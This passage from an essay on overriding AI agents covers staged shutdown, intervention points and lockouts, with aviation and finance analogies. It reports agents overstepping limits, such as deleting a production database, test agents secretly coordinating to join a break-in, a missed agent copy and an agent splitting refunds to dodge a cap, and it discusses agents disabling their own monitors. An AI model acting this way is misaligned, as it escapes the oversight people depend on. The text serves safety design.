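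Unclear authority was the main problem, but putting the controller in charge would not have solved it. He spoke only to the Tupolev, so the Boeing crew would still have had no reason to ignore TCAS. Final authority had to rest with something that could coordinate both aircraft within seconds. The case therefore counts against human override in one situation, where a person gives a late instruction without knowing what the automatic systems are doing. A supervisor of several software agents could make the same mistake. If two agents are about to pay the same invoice and have agreed that the first will cancel, a supervisor who stops the second may leave the invoice unpaid.

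TCAS did not work perfectly either. It kept instructing the Boeing to descend while the Tupolev was descending towards the same point. According to the BFU, an upgrade that already existed would have reversed the instruction to the Boeing in time for its crew to avoid the collision.

The later rule also leaves people with considerable authority. Pilots can still refuse an automatic instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and they must obey the controller until TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who made the opposite mistake to the Tupolev crew by ignoring the controller when TCAS had issued only a traffic alert. Even with a clear rule, crews need training because they have only seconds to remember which instruction takes priority.

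### Having an override and relying on one

An objection is to relying on an override, rather than to having one, if it would no longer apply to a company that kept the override but planned as if nobody would use it in time. PocketOS, for example, could have stored its backups elsewhere and limited its access tokens' permissions, and still been able to shut the agent down.

A company that plans this way largely avoids the worry about false assurance and the cost of keeping someone on watch, and no employee has to take the blame for failing to do the impossible. These problems are strong objections to relying on an override when the intervention window is short.

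Theft, accidental stops, half-finished work, conflicting instructions and bad judgement are objections to having an override, because they remain possible whether or not anyone relies on it. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could have shut off the pumps even if nobody had been counting on them to intervene. These objections matter most when an override lets someone redirect an agent or switch off a safety system, and least when it only lets the owner end an ordinary office task.

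A rule that someone must eventually be able to stop every agent can therefore be defended against most of the criticism, provided that designers make stopping safe and limit who can do it. It is much harder to defend a rule that someone must be able to stop every action before it takes effect. Many actions happen too fast for any supervisor to stop them in time, and a company that installed a stop button to satisfy the rule might then see no need for separate backups.

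## Staged override: slowing, restricting, pausing and shutting down

With a single off switch, a supervisor can only let the agent carry on or end its work. A staged override adds intermediate steps of increasing force. Escalators have a simple version of this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the "glide stop", which brings an escalator to rest within 60 inches when staff halt it for an ordinary reason, so that nobody falls. The red emergency button stops it immediately, which can injure riders but may save someone whose clothing has caught in the steps.

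Several groups want something similar for software agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions ranging from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose a "graduated containment ladder" to replace the choice between allowing an action and killing the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that people who deploy agents often must choose between seeing only the finished result and approving every step, and conclude that users need controls in between.

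### Five stages for a software agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' requests, decides which to approve, sends the money and emails the customers. The table shows how a staged override of this agent might work.

| Stage | Typical trigger | Who or what may start it | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Refunds go out faster than usual | Monitoring software | Everything, at a lower rate | Lift the limit |
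| Restrict | One tool or type of refund looks wrong | Monitoring software or any employee on duty | Work that doesn't need the blocked tool | Return the permission after a check |
| Pause | Someone needs to look before the agent does more | Monitoring software or any employee on duty | Payments already on their way | Resume from the saved point |
| Hand over | The pause will last longer than customers can wait | The supervisor | The refund service, without the agent | Return the task with a record of what changed |
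| Shut down | A milder stage fails, or serious harm is likely | Any employee on duty, or software in listed emergencies | Only effects outside the system | Restart from a version known to work |

An operator can slow an agent, by limiting how much it can do in a given time, without knowing what is wrong. The program around the model should enforce the limit, because the model only produces requests and the program carries them out. For an agent that issues refunds, the limit should count refunds or dollars instead of commands, since a single command could issue a thousand refunds.

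A restriction removes some of the agent's tools or permissions. The shop might block refunds above $50 but let the agent keep reading requests and drafting replies. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. According to Perez, development continued, but OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

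An agent that loses one tool may get the same result with another. If the refund agent can no longer send bank transfers but can still issue gift cards, the shop will keep losing money. The restriction therefore has to cover every way of paying a customer, and somebody has to list those ways in advance.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as saving the agent's state at the point where it stopped, creating a token for resuming, and waiting until a stated condition is true. A pause can also have a timeout, after which the agent resumes anyway. A timeout makes sense if the agent is waiting for another program to finish a routine check, but it is risky if the agent is waiting for a person who may not have seen the alert.

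A saved state also goes out of date. If the shop pauses the agent for two hours, an employee may pay some of the waiting refunds by hand, and the agent could then pay them again. The agent should recheck each request before it resumes.

Handing the agent's work to a person or a backup program keeps the service going while the agent is stopped. Casper and colleagues describe a small-scale version in Amazon's tools for building agents, called "return of control", which lets a person change the details of a proposed action or add information before it goes ahead. In a full handover, the shop should cut off the agent's access to payments before an employee starts paying refunds, or both may refund the same customer. If nobody is available, a backup program can take over, but it shouldn't use the same model and instructions as the agent, because it might make the same mistakes. A simple backup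 that pays refunds under $20 and queues the rest would be enough for most shops overnight.

Shutting down an agent can involve more than ending one process. Casper and colleagues list tasks for retiring an agent safely, including revoking its credentials, ending its sub-agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for systems that track every sub-process an agent starts or delegates to another agent. Without such a record, staff may miss a copy of the agent, as OpenAI did in July.

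The number of people who can order a shutdown should depend on how dangerous it is to stop. California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. That caution makes sense in a refinery, where a sudden stop can cause an explosion, but isn't needed for an AI agent that issues refunds.

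The system still has to check who is giving the order. Perez cites a case in which an agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down for a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

### How slowing buys time

Suppose the refund agent makes 20 irreversible changes a minute and its supervisor needs three minutes to act after the first alarm. The agent makes 60 changes in that time. If software slows it to one a minute as soon as the alarm goes off, it makes only three.

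The result depends on how quickly the limit takes effect. If the agent makes *a* changes a minute at full speed and *b* when slowed, the limit takes *d* minutes to apply, and the supervisor needs *R* minutes in total, the number of changes is

*n* = *ad* + *b*(*R* − *d*)

With a delay of half a minute, the agent makes 20 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 12.5 changes, about four times as many as with no delay. If the supervisor has to apply the limit herself, it comes too late to prevent any of the 60 changes. Slowing is therefore mostly useful when software does it automatically.

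Slowing also makes early warnings more useful. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 20 steps a minute, that is 11 seconds of warning, much too short for a supervisor who needs three minutes. At one step a minute, it is 3.7 minutes, just long enough. Some warnings would be shorter than the average, so she would still be too late to stop some violations.

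According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's new procedure uses automated alerts to page staff, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have led OpenAI to pause its test after the alert of 27 June. But an agent making 20 changes a minute would make 600 in those 30 minutes. Slowing it to one change a minute while staff investigate would reduce that to 30. OpenAI is building tiered responses, and eventually wants software to shut an agent down automatically when the problem is severe.

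The shop can slow an agent on weak evidence because doing so costs little. Suppose slowing an agent that is working properly for a few minutes costs $5 in delays, while shutting it down costs $500, and either would prevent about $5,000 of damage if the agent were faulty. Slowing is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.1%, compared with 10% for shutting down. If the shop had only an off switch, it should wait for much stronger evidence, and the agent would run at full speed in the meantime.

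All of this assumes that the harm builds up over many actions. At PocketOS, a limit of one command a minute would still have let the delete command through, and the supervisor would have gained time to intervene only after the damage was done.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial markets had runaway programs long before companies used AI agents. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, used a program called a router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the router's failure in *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*. The router contained an old function that Knight no longer meant to use. In late July 2012, the firm installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some orders activated the old function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order,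 so it kept sending more.

Knight Capital's order router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

The router sent roughly 1,500 orders a second, too many for anyone to judge individually. But it ran for 45 minutes, compared with nine seconds at PocketOS, and a person who stopped it after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the damage. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, the router kept sending orders while the firm's technology staff looked for the fault. Engineers naturally try to understand a problem before stopping it, but pausing the router first would have let them investigate without losing about $10 million a minute.

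Knight had not connected its financial risk monitoring tool to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the firm's limits did not stop orders from going out. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that, before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 automated emails about an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

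Even a crude automatic limit could have helped. Suppose the router had to pause after sending 1,000 orders for each customer order, which leaves plenty of room for splitting large orders into small ones. For 212 customer orders, the limit would have been 212,000, which the router would have reached in under two and a half minutes at its average rate. If the losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $24 million by then, or 5% of the actual amount. They probably didn't, so this is only a rough estimate.

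After stopping the router, Knight would still have owned shares it didn't want, and would have had to decide whether to sell them quickly at a bad price or hold them and risk a worse one. Similarly, after shutting down a refund agent, its owner would have to work out which customers had received money by mistake and whether to ask for it back.

### Trading halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

Stock exchanges also slow down a whole market in stages. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in a day. The following year, the industry adopted market-wide "circuit breakers", which halt trading after a large fall. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), one purpose was to give people a better chance to assess information when prices were moving violently.

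MarketBeat (2020) describes the current levels, which count the fall from the previous day's closing price.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The breakers halted trading once in 1997 and not again until March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused a crash. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mad March* (2020), they halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. All four halts came at the 7% level.

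Economists have long disagreed about whether trading halts calm a market or make a panic worse. The main worry is the "magnet effect", in which traders who see the market approaching the threshold for a halt rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger the halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But this is weak evidence of a magnet effect, since people looked at those days because prices had fallen by 7%. A fair comparison would include days when prices fell by 5% or 6% and then recovered.

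The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found the opposite in detailed trading data. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, and share prices steadied afterwards on average. The federation's members run exchanges, so it has some interest in finding that halts work.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that just after trading resumed, prices swung more than they otherwise would have and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. However, trading volume rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

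On three of the four days, the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the remaining session, but on 16 March it fell almost twice as far. On balance, the evidence suggests that halts help, but it comes from only four halts within ten days of the same crisis, so it isn't conclusive.

Market halts are an imperfect comparison for pausing agents, because a halt stops careful buyers as well as panicking sellers, whereas pausing a faulty agent mainly stops the source of the trouble. Traders also know the thresholds that trigger a halt. An agent that knew about a $50 limit on each refund might split a $200 refund into four to finish its task, without intending to deceive anyone. A limit on the total sent to each customer would prevent this.

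The trigger also has to match the harm. A fall in the whole index is a reasonable sign of a panic, but a single firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars without moving the index by nearly 7%, which is why Knight needed a limit on its own router. Similarly, a company that watches only the total number of actions its 100 agents take may not notice one agent going badly wrong.

### Where to interrupt an AI system

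The stages describe how forcefully to intervene. A company or government must also choose where to intervene, which affects how many other people lose service. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, November 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes levels of intervention that run from the physical equipment an AI system needs up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical power to carry out a stop. An intervention owner may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner.

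Perez gives a similar list of places to interrupt an agent, summarised in the table.

| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Commands already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools | The company using the agent | The agent, which may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | Copies started elsewhere |
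| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program and commands already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips in use, if controls cover only new purchases |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Effects outside the data centre |

Cutting the power is the most forceful of these, but it can damage the logs needed to work out what happened, and it doesn't reverse emails or payments already sent. Another possible step is to block communication between agents. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages, although the test was supposed to keep them apart, and 700 of them joined the attack. Closing that channel might have disrupted their cooperation while leaving each agent running.

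Feldgoise and colleagues stress that most levels allow both precise and blunt actions. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blunter actions cause more disruption, so the aim is to find the least disruptive action that will stop the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its developer noticing may require organisations that have never worked together to take several broader actions at once.

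A precise intervention takes time, however, because the people responding need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it, who controls that action, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. Suppose an agent on a server shared by 500 businesses is causing $2,000 of damage a minute, and finding the right account will take ten minutes. Waiting would cost $20,000, while shutting down the server immediately would cost each business $30, or $15,000 in total. Shutting it down is therefore better, and the operator can then restore service to the businesses that weren't involved.

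A stop can also be broader than anyone wanted because the system lacks a precise control. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez notes that access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5 becoming available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government.

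Finding the right person to call could easily take longer than stopping the system, so companies should agree on contacts and permissions before an incident. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make part of this preparation compulsory and would require some developers to have both narrow and broad means of stopping their systems.

### Delays, half-finished work and false alarms

Stages can delay a shutdown that should have happened immediately. If a company tries slowing, restricting, pausing and handing over in turn, and waits two minutes after each to see whether it has worked, it will take eight minutes to reach the shutdown. A nervous employee might also choose the mildest option because it is the easiest to justify to a manager.

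Operators therefore need to be able to go straight to the strongest stage. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override all other functions. An agent's control panel could likewise have a shutdown button that works at any stage. Software can also skip stages when it detects one of a short list of emergencies, such as an attempt to delete backups.

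People need to know that a stop button exists and feel free to use it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, but reminding people costs very little.

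A partial stop can also leave data inconsistent, sometimes in ways that a complete stop would not. If the shop blocks the refund agent's payments but not its emails, the agent may tell customers that their money is on its way when it isn't. The shop should restrict related actions together and, where possible, let the agent finish or cancel the current refund first. If the current refund is the problem, the shop should block it immediately and correct the records later.

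False alarms are harder to deal with, because the sensitive triggers that make early stages useful also produce more of them. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are going wrong. It catches nine of these but also flags 2% of the others, or about 200. If every flag pages a supervisor, fewer than one page in 20 will be about a real problem, and she will soon start responding more slowly. Knight's staff had presumably learned to ignore automated emails in a similar way.

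Stages can reduce this problem if the early ones don't involve a person. The monitor could slow each flagged task automatically and page the supervisor only if the suspicious behaviour continued for another minute. If that removed nine tenths of the false alarms and missed one more real problem, she would get 28 calls a day instead of 209, eight of them real. The extra minute would allow only one more change in each faulty task, because the agent would already be running slowly.

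The company would have to measure whether this works. Khan and colleagues want companies to set formal targets for the maximum time an agent takes to halt, the probability that an intervention succeeds, and the conditions for recovery. Separate targets for each stage would be more useful than one set for all of them, since an agent that slows down within a second may still take several minutes to shut down.

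The software that enforces the stages also needs protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. An agent that could change its own speed limit or turn off its monitor would pose a similar danger, so the company should run the limit and the monitor under an account that the agent can't use.

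## Scenario-limited override: who has the last word in which situations

In scenario-limited override, a person's authority over an automated system depends on the situation. A self-service checkout lets customers scan their shopping but calls an employee when someone buys alcohol. Anti-lock brakes instead limit the person's control. They briefly release the wheels even while the driver is pressing the pedal as hard as possible, because a car with locked wheels can't steer.

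The checkout follows a call-in rule, which means the system works by itself but must involve a person in listed situations. The brakes use a lockout, which means a person is in control but the system weakens or blocks their input in listed situations. Call-in rules protect against the machine's mistakes and lockouts against the person's. An AI agent can have both a call-in rule and a lockout.

### What the list leaves out

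Call-in rules save people's attention for the cases that need it. Herrmann describes an AI system that decides when a warehouse should reorder goods. Herrmann wants a person to be able to review an order and adjust its quantity or timing before it goes out. A warehouse with hundreds of orders a day might require this review only for large orders and orders from new suppliers.

Nobody can list every dangerous situation, so the agent also needs a rule for the ones left off the list. If a company requires approval to delete a database, the agent might overwrite the data instead. It is safer to list what the agent may do alone, such as reading files and running tests, and to call a person for everything else. This causes more interruptions at first, but the company can add actions to the list once people have checked them carefully a few times.

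*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, allows the car to start driving itself only if seven conditions hold. For example, the driver must be belted in and available, the car must have passed its own checks, and the road must physically separate the two directions of traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. If any condition stops holding, the car must normally ask the driver to take over.

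A call-in rule sets out when a person has to be involved, and it shouldn't prevent them from stepping in at other times.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16 fighter. The laboratory helped develop software called Auto GCAS, which it believes can prevent 98% of them.

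Auto GCAS continuously calculates how long the aircraft has before it would hit the ground. A fixed minimum altitude would not work, because a fast jet in a steep dive could be too late to recover by the time it reached that altitude. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles, and found that the pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The developers therefore set the software to act when the pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left.

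Waiting this long makes the software much better at recognising an emergency. A pilot two seconds from the ground may be attacking a target, but one who is still heading down with half a second left to react is almost certainly in trouble. Taking over so late also takes very little control away from the pilot, since hardly anyone could see the danger and respond in half a second.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing unnecessary activations, which interrupt pilots who are in no danger, above recovering the aircraft. A fighter that pulls up unexpectedly can spoil an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft, and pilots who distrust the software may turn it off. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that pilots may also find a recovery unnecessary if it is too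 gentle, because they could have waited longer and pulled harder.

A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three unwanted pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying by his squadron. He said early users often complained about pull-ups that happened while they were firing at ground targets. This is only one pilot's account, but it suggests that most flights have no unwanted pull-ups.

The pilot still has the last word. Defence Blog notes that the software needs no action from the pilot but has an override. It can therefore recover the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious, and a conscious pilot can reject a mistaken recovery.

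Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. His F-16 rolled upright, climbed at five times the force of gravity and levelled off. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, couldn't tell at first whether the software or the student had done it, and found out only from a cockpit recording. People who supervise AI agents could also have difficulty telling who or what took an action, so an agent's log should record whether each action came from the agent, a person or an automatic safeguard.

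Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the software with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16 and benefits from a high count, but there is little doubt that a case like the student's was a save.

### When a car may ignore its driver

Regulation 157 applies at speeds of up to 130 km/h. According to its introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time." But under paragraph 6.3.6, the car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's steering, braking or accelerating if it "has detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input."

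For example, if a driver looks up from a phone, grabs the wheel and steers towards a lorry in the next lane, the car is allowed to stay in its lane. This exception applies only when the danger comes from what the driver is doing, so a car can't ignore the driver's input merely because its software would drive better.

Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent the collision. For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of *v*²/(2 × 5) metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 130 km/h this is about 130 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds. At 60 km/h it is 28 metres, or 1.7 seconds. Drivers in simulators took 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking, so a driver who makes such a mistake will often have no time to notice and correct it.

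Outside such emergencies, the driver has more authority, but the car still filters out accidental inputs. Steering overrides the car only above a certain force and duration, and this threshold depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. Braking harder than the car always overrides it. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but only if the car continues to meet the regulation. This difference between the pedals is sensible because braking by mistake is usually less dangerous than accelerating by mistake.

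If the car is already braking or swerving to avoid a collision, it may also wait until the danger has passed before letting the driver switch the system off.

The weakness of paragraph 6.3.6 is that the driver may have seen something the sensors missed. If a wheel comes off a lorry ahead, the driver might steer away from it and accept a scrape with the car alongside. A car that hasn't detected the wheel would register only the risk created by the steering, and the paragraph has no exception for this case. It also allows the car to suppress the driver's input but doesn't require this, so two cars that both meet the regulation may respond differently to the same driver.

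None of the four later supplements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) appears to change the paragraph. A fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a new regulation on automated driving. The United Nations (2026) sent out a draft of that regulation on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries and organisations object.

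### Airbus and Boeing

Many modern airliners have no direct mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Computers process the pilot's input first, so designers must decide whether to let the computers block it.

Airbus flight computers let pilots fly up to certain limits but not exceed them, which is why people call these hard limits. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) lists the limits that apply in "normal law", the computers' usual mode. They cover speed, how steeply the aircraft climbs, descends or banks, the load on its structure, and its angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

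Boeing has traditionally used soft limits. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes the company's principle that "the pilot is the final authority". On the Boeing 777, pilots get warnings and the controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but pilots can exceed the limit by using more force. Boeing's principle is more an aim than a guarantee, since the software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' corrections.

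Hard limits are meant to guard against human error, which contributes to most airline accidents. A frightened pilot may pull too hard and stall the aircraft, or bank so steeply that it rolls over. Airbus also wants pilots to be able to use the aircraft's full safe performance. With a hard limit, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, while a pilot with soft limits has to judge how far it is safe to pull. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* adds that using the same limits on every model made training and maintenance cheaper.

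The case for soft limits is that an emergency may be worse than anything the designers anticipated. Airbus limited its aircraft to 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an Airbus pilot who worked for the US pilots' union. He accepted that pulling more than 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but pointed out that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

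A rough calculation shows how much height the extra force could save. An aircraft flying at speed *v* and descending at angle *θ* needs about *v*²(1 − cos *θ*)/((*n* − 1)*g*) metres of height to level off, where *n* is the load factor (2.5 or 3.8) and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 180 metres per second and 20 degrees, it needs about 130 metres at 2.5 g and 70 metres at 3.8 g. A pilot with 100 metres left could therefore level off in time under the soft limit, but not at 2.5 g. However, a slower aircraft might stall before reaching even 2.5 g, making the extra authority useless or dangerous.

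Airbus reports that accidents caused by loss of control in flight are 89% less common in the latest generation of airliners with this kind of protection. The figure is good evidence that newer aircraft are safer, but they differ from older ones in other ways too, so the protection may not account for the whole difference. The figure also does not show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in the protected group. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety recommendation for new aircraft, accepts either kind of limit.

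Airbus's hard limits also depend on the situation. They remain after any single failure but can disappear after several. Airbus's *Safety beyond standard* (2023) explains that the computers then move to "alternate law", in which the pilot has to keep the limits in mind. This is sensible, because a computer with unreliable data shouldn't overrule the pilot. But pilots then get more authority when the aircraft is already in trouble, and they have had little practice at flying without protection. Airbus has added more alerts and protections to alternate law since 2020, which should help.

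### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that measure its speed, altitude and angle of attack began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand. The crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. They realised that the captain's display was unreliable, but none of the messages pointed to a problem with the flight controls.

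Two minutes later, the nose dropped sharply. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, 12 of them seriously.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, explains why the computers overruled the captain. They normally averaged the angles of attack from two of the three units and used the third as a check. Simulations reproduced the error in the following steps:

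1. One unit sent a false angle. The computers noticed that it disagreed with the others, ignored it, and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The false angle lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit permanently.
3. Exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the unit was sending another false angle, of 50.6°. The software accepted this reading without comparing it with the others.
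4. The computers averaged 50.6° with the correct value of 2.3° and got about 26°, which meant the aircraft was about to stall.

The stall protection and a second mechanism, meant to keep the nose from rising at high speed, then pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

Using the middle of the three values would have avoided the error. Airbus had considered that two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct. The designers solved that problem but left a gap that peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests all missed.

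The nose dropped a second time two minutes and 41 seconds after the first, and the captain's sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. By then some of the computers had detected internal disagreements and handed their tasks to others. But the replacements received the same false data and ran the same faulty software, so they produced the same error. The computers switched to alternate law around the time of the second drop.

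A soft limit would probably have reduced the first drop, because the captain reacted at once, though perhaps not quickly enough to keep everyone in their seats. A switch that turned off the protection would have been too slow for the first drop but might have prevented the second. But the crew would have needed to know what was wrong, and they were still working through a stream of fault messages. According to Flight Deck Friend, Airbus crews can't manually select "direct law", the mode in which all these protections are off.

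Qantas 72 is a strong reason not to assume that a lockout will activate only when it should, but a weaker reason to reject lockouts in general. It was the only known case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Nobody knows how many stalls the same protection prevented during those hours, but preventing even a few would have made it worthwhile. Airbus also redesigned the software afterwards.

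The designers had limited the harm by restricting when the protections could act. Below 500 feet, the protection against stalling needed two seconds of high readings before it intervened, and the computers rejected any unit whose readings were wrong for more than one second. The mechanism that countered a rising nose worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The false readings therefore couldn't have pushed the aircraft into the ground just before landing.

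A more recent case ended better because the pilots could still choose. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes a small aircraft near Denver whose automatic landing system took over when the cabin air became dangerously thin. Thin air can make pilots pass out, but these two had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They considered the ice, cloud and mountains and let the system land. They could have overridden it if it had been doing something dangerous.

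### Four questions for an AI agent

An AI agent's designer can decide who should have the last word by asking four questions about any action that might do harm, whether the agent or a person wants to take it:

1. **Is it reversible?** If people can cheaply undo the action, the agent can take it without asking.
2. **How long is the window?** If the action is irreversible but can wait, the agent should ask a person first.
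3. **Who performs better in this situation?** If the action can't wait and the agent does better in the time available, the agent should act. If a person would judge better but can't answer in time, the agent should take a milder step that people can undo, and call someone.
4. **How reliably can the system recognise the situation?** If it often gets this wrong, people should be able to push through any limit on their input.

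A lockout therefore needs to meet stricter conditions than a call-in rule. It makes sense only if the person's mistake would be hard to undo, there is too little time to correct it, the system does better than the person, and the system rarely misjudges the situation. Auto GCAS comes close to meeting all four conditions, and its designers still gave the pilot an override.

The answer to the question about recognition can be a number. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real when the system detects it, *h* the probability that a person would then make the wrong choice, *L* the loss from that choice, and *C* the loss from blocking a person who was right because the alarm was false. If the system always handles a real danger correctly, a lockout is worthwhile when

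*q* > *C*/(*C* + *hL*)

If *C* is $20,000, *L* is $100,000 and *h* is 30%, the danger has to be real at least 40% of the time. If people make the wrong choice only 5% of the time, that minimum rises to 80%.

Few detectors of rare events are that good. In the refund agent example, fewer than one in 20 of the monitor's alarms were about a real problem. Auto GCAS avoids this many false alarms by waiting to act until harmless explanations are very unlikely.

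Companies can test a trigger on old records before they rely on it. Herrmann suggests something similar for a factory where an AI system warns of failing pumps. If the operator raises the threshold for a warning, she can check whether the system would still have warned about past failures. But old records can't show how the trigger will handle a situation that has never occurred before, as was the case with Qantas 72.

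A lockout should therefore also be short, and repeated activations should count as evidence that something is wrong with it. For example, after an agent overrules its supervisor once, it could need her consent to do so again that day.

### A coding agent that deletes data

Deleting a file is reversible if the system keeps a copy. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours, which meant an agent could safely carry out many deletions alone that had previously needed a person's approval.

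A permanent deletion can nearly always wait. Keeping an unwanted database for another day usually costs a few dollars at most, so the agent should ask a person and wait for approval. The PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, but its speed wouldn't have mattered if a person had to approve it first.

The person is also more likely than the agent to know which data customers depend on. But this knowledge helps only if they read the request, so the agent should ask only about permanent deletions.

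The service that stores the data, not the agent, should determine whether a deletion is permanent, because the service can check whether the database is live and whether a separate backup exists. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. If the service can't tell whether a deletion is permanent, it should treat it as permanent.

The system shouldn't block an owner from deleting data just because people delete the wrong things too. It can't reliably distinguish a mistaken order from a good one, and the owner may have a legal duty to erase the data. It is better to require confirmation, for example by listing what will be deleted and asking the owner to type the name of the database.

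### An agent that blocks cyberattacks

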